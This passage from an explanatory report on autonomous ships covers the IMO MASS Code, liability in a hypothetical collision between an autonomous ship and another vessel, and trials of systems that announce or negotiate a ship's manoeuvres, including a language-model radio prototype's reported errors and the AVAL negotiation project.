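The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides whether the existing rules are insufficient for a ship and the Code should therefore apply. It also approves the ship's design and operation, the number of people in the remote operation centre and, where the centre handles several ships, a plan for sharing out the watches. It may agree to waive chapters of the Code's technical part.

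The flag state may also treat the centre as an extension of the ship's bridge and apply the STCW watchkeeping standards there. According to IMO's report, one delegation objected that nobody yet has enough experience to decide whether a centre can count as part of the bridge. The final text lets each government decide, so operators doing the same work could be subject to different watchkeeping rules.

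The Code does not settle who pays after a collision. During the debate, one state stressed the importance of liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with more autonomy, and reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* identifies the treatment of coastal states as one point on which the Code must fit the law of the sea. The adopted resolution urges governments to facilitate these ships' operation only if they are satisfied that the ships comply with the Code and any additional safety measures.

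IMO plans to adopt the binding version of the MASS Code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Several delegations thought 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. IMO kept its target but acknowledged that it was ambitious. It also postponed a proposal on the interaction between people and automation to a trial period called the "experience-building phase". It was due to start developing the framework for that phase in December 2026.

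### Who would be responsible after a failed agreement

Suppose two cargo ships are approaching each other head-on in open international waters, 6 miles apart and each making 15 knots. One of them, own ship, has nobody on board. Its supervisor and master work in the same centre ashore. Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard, and the system plans one of 30 degrees.

The supervisor vetoes the turn and calls the target vessel, and the two agree to pass starboard to starboard. Own ship then turns 30 degrees to port, but at the same moment the target vessel's officer turns 30 degrees to starboard, despite the agreement. On the timings used earlier for an operator at the controls, the ships are 3.8 miles apart when they turn, and they collide nearly nine minutes later. If both had turned to starboard then, they would have passed 1.9 miles apart.

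The supervisor has the weakest case. No immediate danger justified breaking Rule 14, and the system had offered a safe alternative. The supervisor can point out that the other officer broke a promise, but that officer made the turn the rules lead everyone to expect, and the supervisor had nearly nine minutes to notice. Returning to the system's planned course within three minutes would still have taken own ship past the target at about 1.3 miles, ignoring the time needed to turn.

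It is less clear whether Rule 2 applies to the supervisor personally. The rule mentions the owner, the master and the crew, while the MASS Code distinguishes remote operators from "onboard crew". A court could treat an operator as crew because the work is the same, but a defence lawyer could argue that someone in an office hundreds of miles away is not crew in the ordinary sense. The owner would probably have to pay for the supervisor's negligence either way, so the question matters more for prosecution and for the supervisor's career.

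The master has overall responsibility under the Code and should have access to the ship's alerts. That supports holding the master accountable for allowing the agreement or failing to notice it. But having overall responsibility does not mean the master was personally careless. The captain of *CMA CGM Florida*, for example, heard about the encounter only seconds before the collision. The master's position would be much worse if standing orders had encouraged operators to arrange unusual passings by radio, or if the master had heard the call and let it continue.

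**The owner and the company running the remote operations centre** may be separate businesses, since the Code permits a specialised company to manage remote operations. After a collision, the other ship's owner would normally claim against the autonomous ship's owner, who might then try to recover the money from that company. The company's procedures would be important evidence. If it had left one person to supervise too many ships, or had penalised overrides without restricting radio agreements, it would be hard to blame the supervisor alone.

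**The system's maker** has a good defence because the plan the supervisor rejected was lawful and safe. The supervisor might argue that the system should have warned that a port turn was contrary to Rule 14, or sounded an alarm when the target turned the wrong way. The Code partly supports this argument because it recommends giving operators accurate and timely information and feedback. The maker's defence would be weaker if its system switched off all collision warnings after a veto.

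The target vessel followed Rule 14, but its officer had accepted a proposal to do something else. That encouraged own ship to turn into the target's path, and the officer failed to correct the mistake for nearly nine minutes. Both ships would therefore probably share the blame. The 1910 Collision Convention divides the loss in proportion to each ship's fault. The 80/20 division in the *Mineral Dampier* case arose from different facts and does not predict the result here.

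Small changes to the story would shift the balance. The table gives the likely direction, though a court would look at many more details.

| Change to the example | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A different ship answered the call | More blame for own ship, because the target never agreed to anything |
| The supervisor made the agreement but left the planner in control, and the planner turned to starboard while the target turned to port | More blame for the supervisor, and perhaps for a maker that provided no way to enter the agreement |
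| A third ship made the starboard turn dangerous | Less blame for the supervisor, if slowing down would not have been enough |
| The ships met on American inland waters | More blame for the target, because the agreement was lawful and its officer broke it |

### Whether the collision rules need amending

The example supports the view that the COLREGs are sufficient. Rule 14 covers the manoeuvre and Rule 2 covers the excuse, even though nobody was on board own ship. The MASS Code likewise requires autonomous ships to comply with the existing rules. The officers surveyed by Hannaford and colleagues mostly favoured the existing wording, and Porathe also opposes putting figures in the rules. Special rules for autonomous ships would also force officers on other ships to work out whether an approaching ship was autonomous before deciding what to do.

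Supporters of amendment can point to terms whose meaning depended on having people on board, such as "crew", "look-out" and "in sight". The duties of give-way and stand-on vessels apply only when ships are in sight of each other, which Rule 3 defines as one being able to be "observed visually from the other". If one ship has a crew, its officer can see the other and the definition is met. If neither has a crew, it depends on whether observing by camera counts as observing visually. If it does not, neither ship would be the give-way or stand-on vessel, even on a clear day. The separate rule for ships that cannot see each other would not apply then either, because it covers only ships in or near fog, heavy rain and similar conditions. Only the general duties would remain, such as keeping a look-out and acting in good time.

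This is a good reason to clarify definitions but not to introduce new distances or angles, which the surveyed officers strongly opposed. Most of them supported a special light, but that is a separate proposal because it would not change who gives way.

A bolder amendment would copy the words "Unless otherwise agreed" from the Inland Rules. It would bring the law closer to what some officers already do and let supervisors settle an awkward encounter without breaking a rule. But it would weaken the shared expectation that ships turn to starboard when communication fails. In the example, it would have changed how a court divided the blame but would not have kept the ships apart.

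IMO's committees began reviewing their treaties with autonomous ships in mind in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Cyprus Mail reports that the binding Code may come with a new SOLAS chapter. The COLREGs are a separate treaty with their own amendment procedure, so a binding Code would not by itself change what "in sight" means or make a starboard-to-starboard agreement lawful.

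## Trials of systems that tell or negotiate a ship's intentions

Ships can lawfully share much more information than they do now, some of it without anyone speaking. Engineers have tested equipment that shows when software is steering a ship, broadcasts the ship's planned route, answers questions about that route or agrees a manoeuvre with another ship. A light showing that software is steering does not commit the ship to any action, whereas an accepted proposal gives the other ship's officer a reason to rely on a particular turn.

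### Showing that software is steering

Porathe suggests that a ship in autonomous mode should show a purple all-round light in the dark and add the letter "A" to its AIS symbol on other ships' screens. "Autonomous mode" means that a program is making and carrying out the decisions, even if an officer is standing by. If a supervisor took over during an encounter, the light and the "A" would presumably disappear. An officer on the other ship would learn that a person was now steering, but not what that person meant to do.

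The argument for marking autonomous ships is that their software follows the COLREGs, so an officer who recognises one can predict its actions. Porathe concedes that this may not always work. For example, the software may classify visibility as restricted when the officer does not, and the two would then apply different rules.

### Broadcasting the planned route

A ship can reveal more by sending its next few waypoints to every ship within radio range. In the earlier crossing example, suppose the target vessel's route turns north after ten minutes. A planner that assumes a straight course predicts a collision after 20 minutes, but one that receives the route can calculate that the ships will stay at least 2.8 miles apart.

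The same information could have helped the ferry *St. Germain* and the bulk carrier *Adarte*, whose collision in the English Channel Porathe recounts. *Adarte*'s pilot assumed that the ferry would cross ahead and turned to starboard in small steps to give way, but the ferry's captain was turning to port to pass down the outside of the traffic lanes.

Porathe describes route exchange over AIS, and Zhang and colleagues recommend standardised data sharing over its successor, the VHF data exchange system. The ship's computer would send its waypoints and expected times in a common format. The receiving ship would draw them on its chart and use them instead of a straight-line projection to calculate the CPA. Each change of plan, including any the supervisor makes by overriding the system, would need a new message so that the receiving ship doesn't rely on a route the sender has abandoned.

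Route exchange also has to fit the COLREGs. Once there is a risk of collision, the target in the example is the stand-on vessel and may not be free to make the turn it has announced. Porathe wants ships to coordinate long before that, to avoid close encounters altogether. In a 2014 simulator study of the Humber Estuary, 11 bridge officers, pilots, harbour masters and traffic operators were positive about seeing other ships' intentions. Their approval is weaker evidence for route exchange than a fall in close encounters or overrides would be.

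### Answering questions by radio

*Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator test of a program that can explain to an officer why a ship is turning, which a broadcast route cannot do. The program is meant to let other ships and shore stations question an autonomous ship in ordinary language, so that the supervisor has fewer radio calls to answer.

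Hodne and Skåden (2022), in *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces*, explain how such a system works, using an earlier prototype:

1. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text.
2. The program adds this text to a written description of the ship's situation, including its course and what it intends to do.
3. A language model writes a likely reply.
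4. A synthetic voice reads the reply aloud. (The 2022 prototype only displayed it.)

In 2022, the researchers wrote the description in step 2 by hand, but on a working ship it would come from the sensors and the planner.

Seven ship officers and two traffic operators tried the 2022 prototype, which used the language model GPT-3. The officers had to deal with an autonomous ship on a collision course with theirs. Eight of the nine participants felt they understood the situation, but the conversations show that this feeling may be unreliable. When one officer asked for a closest point of approach of 0.3 miles, the speech recognition transcribed it as 70.3, and the program replied that it would keep 70.3 miles away. The program also accepted another officer's order to steer 280 degrees at full speed, which he laughingly said would make the ship crash into his.

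Six participants tried speaking to the prototype, and it garbled the words of five. They used their own computers and an ordinary web browser's speech recognition, so the result is a poor guide to what a purpose-built system could do in 2026. Even a system that gets 98% of words right would get at least one word wrong in about a quarter of 15-word messages, assuming its errors are independent.

In the 2024 simulator test, the program gave coherent answers, but participants trusted it less than a human officer, who handled the same scenario according to Boerger (2025) in *AI in marine radio*. Hodne and colleagues give three reasons for the lower trust: the program had no connection to the ship's autonomy system, so some answers were wrong; its voice lacked intonation; and participants felt that it could not collaborate.

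Newer speech and language models are far better than those of 2022 and should mishear less and sound more natural, but they cannot make up for the missing connection to the planner. Without information about the planner's next action, a program can still give wrong answers, and a more fluent model only makes those answers more convincing.

Several groups have continued this work. Kim, at Chungnam National University in South Korea, combines speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice for use over VHF. The model learns IMO's standard radio phrases. *From Voice to Mutual Understanding* (2025) sets out a similar vision for ships, their crews and traffic services ashore.

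In Britain, the company Marine AI began a trial around the start of September 2025, according to SWZ|Maritime's *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (2025). RINA's *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* describes a plan for an uncrewed Oceanus12 vessel to talk to the Royal Navy's test ship *Patrick Blackett* and the uncrewed submarine *Excalibur* off Plymouth and Portsmouth. Talking to these cooperative partners would be easier than talking to a tired officer with a poor radio and little English.

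Fraunhofer CML, a German research centre, is developing voice control for orders given on a ship's own bridge. Its system repeats each order back and checks the situation before carrying it out. The same two steps would have caught both the 70.3 miles and the order to steer into the other ship.

These systems mainly help people who want to question an autonomous ship, and do less for a supervisor who wants something from the other ship. Four of the seven officers in the 2022 test said they would rather slow down or hold their course and let the autonomous ship resolve the situation than talk to it. The prototype's button for calling a human operator was the first choice of four of the nine participants, although the button did not work.

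### Agreeing on which rule applies

In a prototype from 2021, two ships' computers compare their assessments of an encounter before either ship manoeuvres. Its designers sorted encounters on the open sea into 28 types and gave each type a standard message with a diagram. The computers exchange these messages over AIS.

The ship that first detects a risk opens the dialogue and sends its figures for distance, bearing and CPA. The other ship's computer compares them with its own. If the figures match, the first computer sends the type of encounter and its assessment of which rule applies, and the officers on both ships confirm. If they differ, both officers get a warning.

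In the designers' example, one ship is approaching another from behind at an angle, near the boundary between overtaking and crossing. If the ships are more than 1.8 miles apart, the faster one is overtaking and must keep clear. Below that distance, the encounter looks like a crossing in which the slower one must give way. If the slower ship's officer assesses the encounter at 2.3 miles and the faster ship's officer at 1.5 miles, each could conclude that the other must give way, and neither would turn. The prototype would reveal the disagreement while the ships still had room to turn.

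The agreement covers the situation, the rule and when to start acting, but not the course or speed, which each officer still has to choose. A supervisor could therefore change the size of a turn without breaking the agreement.

### Negotiating the manoeuvre

The Polish project AVAL (Autonomous Vessel with an Air Look) let two ships agree on a turn. *Inference Processes in the Automatic Communication System for Autonomous Vessels* (Pańka and Wołejsza, 2023) describes a system whose messages each have a type, such as a question, and a category, such as information, intention or permission. The messages it sends depend on the distance between the ships.

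| Distance apart | What the system does |
|---|---|
| More than 8 miles | Observes the other ship |
| 3 to 8 miles | Exchanges data, proposes manoeuvres and negotiates |
| 2 to 3 miles | Checks that both ships are doing what they agreed, and tries again if not |
| Less than 2 miles | Acts even if own ship is the stand-on vessel, and asks the other ship for specific action |
| Too close for one ship to avoid a collision alone | Demands a coordinated manoeuvre, without negotiating |
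| Too close to avoid a collision at all | Suggests manoeuvres that would reduce the damage |

In one head-on simulation, the ships Alfa and Beta first exchanged their routes, speeds and minimum passing distances. Alfa then proposed a turn of 8 degrees to starboard, and Beta proposed one of 12 degrees. Beta's system refused Alfa's proposal, reporting that it needed a closest point of approach of 1.5 miles. Alfa's system increased its turn to 12 degrees, Beta's accepted, and the ships passed 1.5 miles apart.

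Pańka and Wołejsza also replayed the encounter between *Baltic Ace* and *Corvus J*, which collided after their crews agreed by radio on a manoeuvre that broke the rules. In the replay, *Corvus J* announced a turn of 35 degrees to starboard, *Baltic Ace* accepted, and they passed a mile apart. Part of the improvement probably came from starting earlier. If the ships were on an exact collision course at the speeds in the replay, *Corvus J* would have had to turn about 11 minutes before impact to pass a mile away. The real crews first spoke eight minutes before the collision, when the same turn would have left about 0.7 miles between the ships.

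After more than 30 simulations, the project moved to a ship-handling centre on Lake Silm in Iława. It ran 82 random scenarios with four vessels, two of which were autonomous and negotiated with each other while avoiding the other two. Another 60 scenarios with two vessels tested last-moment manoeuvres. In September 2020, the system ran on the ferries *Wolin* and *Gryf*, which sail between Poland and Sweden. The ferries were on a collision course, and after the negotiation *Wolin* followed a new route and passed *Gryf* at the chosen distance of half a mile.

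No test ended in a collision. This shows that the messages work between ships that both have the system, in open water and good visibility. It is weaker evidence of safety, because even if the 142 lake scenarios had been a random sample of real encounters, the result would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 2%. The criterion for success in last-moment manoeuvres was a CPA not smaller than zero. Since a distance cannot be negative, this presumably means only that the vessels did not touch.

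### One negotiation, step by step

This example combines features of AVAL and the 2021 prototype. Two ships with compatible equipment approach each other exactly head-on, each at 15 knots. Own ship's minimum passing distance is 1 mile and the target vessel's is 1.5 miles.

| Step | What happens | Failure of voice radio it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | At 8 miles, own ship sends a message to the target's radio identity number, and the systems compare positions and courses | The wrong ship answers |
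| Propose | Own ship offers to turn 8° to starboard, and the target 12° to starboard | Someone mishears or misunderstands |
| Check against the rules | Both turns comply with Rule 14, but the ships would pass at only 1.25 miles, so the target's system refuses | The agreement breaks a rule or leaves too little room |
| Accept | Own ship offers 12°, and the target's system accepts | The promise contains no course or time |
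| Confirm | Both systems send back the full agreement and display it to the people in charge | People on the same ship understand it differently |
| Monitor | The ships are on their new courses at 7.2 miles, and each system keeps checking the other ship's course | Nobody notices that a ship has not turned |
| Fall back | If a check fails, own ship turns further and alerts its supervisor | The ships go on talking until it is too late |

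A false position can still cause errors at every step, because both systems may be using the same wrong data. Each ship should therefore check the data it receives against its own radar.

The small turns may also fail to meet Rule 8. A 12-degree turn is enough for two ships that have agreed on it, but the crew of a third ship, who have not seen the messages, may not notice it.

### When the other ship does not cooperate

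Many small vessels will not have compatible equipment. The ferries and the vessels on the lake used encrypted radio modems instead of AIS, which made messages harder to tamper with but meant that only ships with the same modems could exchange them.

In a head-on encounter, own ship has to turn to starboard whether or not the target replies. If the target holds its course, own ship can still pass at 1.5 miles by turning further. The table shows how quickly the necessary turn grows while the system waits for a reply.

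| Distance when own ship is on its new course | Turn needed to pass at 1.5 miles |
|---|---|
| 7.2 miles | 24° |
| 5 miles | 35° |
| 3 miles | 60° |
| 2 miles | 97° |

At 7.2 miles, the agreement reduces own ship's turn by only 12 degrees, so the system should not delay a lawful manoeuvre to get one. If it waited until 3 miles to negotiate again, most supervisors would probably have taken over already.

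Suppose the target accepts and then does nothing. Own ship's 12-degree turn alone would give a closest point of approach (CPA) of about 0.75 miles. If the system detects this after two minutes, a further 14-degree turn restores the full 1.5 miles. If the target instead turns 12 degrees to port, which cancels out own ship's turn, the system has to treat the agreement as void and respond to what the target is actually doing.

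A stand-on vessel has less freedom to manoeuvre, so an early answer from the give-way vessel is more useful to the stand-on vessel's supervisor and may remove the reason to take over. But a give-way vessel that does not answer may still be about to make an ordinary turn.

Encounters with several ships are harder still. AVAL takes all of them into account when it calculates a manoeuvre, but it negotiates with each one separately. If own ship has agreed on a turn with one vessel and a second refuses it, own ship may have to renegotiate with the first. Three Norwegian officers wanted to use the radio in an encounter with two oncoming ships, which would require this kind of coordination.

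AVAL could not have offered those officers the manoeuvre they preferred, because it plans according to the COLREGs. The only exception it can request is permission to pass the other ship at less than that ship's preferred distance.

### Overriding a manoeuvre that two ships have agreed

AVAL can act as an adviser, waiting for the navigator on board to accept both the message and the manoeuvre. It can also work under supervision, displaying both but sending the message and starting the manoeuvre without waiting for approval. This saves time, but it can commit the ship to a manoeuvre before the supervisor has understood the encounter.

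An override then replaces the plan and breaks an agreement that the other ship is relying on. In the head-on example, if own ship's supervisor cancels the turn, the ships will pass at half the agreed distance unless the target turns further. A sensible system would send the other ship a cancellation as soon as the supervisor took control, and would show the supervisor what the other ship expected.

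Hodne and Skåden discuss whether outsiders should be able to change an autonomous ship's plan. A competitor could slow the ship down with unnecessary requests, and an attacker could try to steer it into danger. Having a person approve every change would guard against this but might overwhelm a supervisor responsible for several ships. They suggest that the system could accept small changes automatically and ask a person about larger ones. But even a small turn can be dangerous if another ship is close.

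The trials do not test whether an accepted agreement changes how often a supervisor takes over. Pańka and Wołejsza measured success by passing distance, and Hodne and colleagues looked at trust from the other ship's side. An agreement might well reassure a supervisor who would otherwise take over, but it might also lead to more overrides because the supervisor has another message to question.

### Traffic services as a go-between

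In busy coastal waters, a person ashore could connect ships that cannot exchange data. Vessel traffic services (VTS) are shore stations that monitor ships and give them information, advice, warnings and instructions. These stations already intervene often. Porathe reports that the service at Brevik in Norway asked ships to depart from their planned routes 623 times in 2015.

*The Role of VTS Operators in New Maritime Safety Situations* (Baldauf, Kitada and Froholdt, 2023) describes a pilot study with 14 working VTS operators in a German simulator. The operators handled a crossing encounter twice, first with crews on both ships and then with a control centre in Indonesia steering the stand-on vessel. Instructors played the ships' officers, and replies from the control centre took 15 to 20 seconds.

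The published timings cover two operators. One first called 12 minutes before the closest approach when both ships had crews, and 17 minutes before when one was remote-controlled. The other first called 12 minutes before in both cases. When one ship was remote-controlled, both operators ordered a turn to starboard 8 minutes before the closest approach. When both ships had crews, one operator ordered a turn to starboard 4 minutes before, and the other only gave advice.

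Baldauf and colleagues conclude that operators acted earlier and more strictly when a remote-controlled ship was involved. The evidence is thin, partly because the ships were probably closing much faster in the second run. They were 5.3 miles apart twelve minutes before the closest approach, compared with 3.25 miles in the first run. The operators had also just practised on a similar encounter. But their comments support the conclusion. One said the remote-controlled ship took up about 80% of their attention, and another did not trust the ship or the people controlling it. A purple light might have a similar effect on officers at sea, at least while autonomous ships are a novelty.

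Extra caution may divert attention from other traffic, and it can lead to conflicting orders. One operator thought the ships had reached an agreement, but suspected that the control centre had already sent the order for a different turn. Another was "quite happy" when the stand-on vessel turned to port, against the rules, because the turn resolved the situation.

The slow replies also kept the channel busy for longer, because other ships used the gaps to make their own calls. Four 15-second delays add up to a minute, or half a mile in the head-on example.

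*VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), a draft guideline from IALA, the international organisation for navigation aids, recommends that vessel traffic services (VTS) be able to reach ships by both voice and data. It also recommends that they know at all times who is in command of each ship and how to contact them. Knowing who is in command matters most during a handover, when a VTS operator might otherwise agree on a manoeuvre with someone who no longer controls the ship.

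IALA also wants every ship to receive the same message, whichever way it arrives. Nearby crews can overhear an agreement made on an ordinary VHF channel and plan around it, but they cannot overhear two computers exchanging data. A traffic service could announce the result by voice while sending it to the autonomous ship as data. It could also call a fishing boat that has only a radio and pass on its reply. Each relay takes time and adds a chance of misunderstanding, so the service would have to start early. Ships on the open sea would not have a traffic service to do this.
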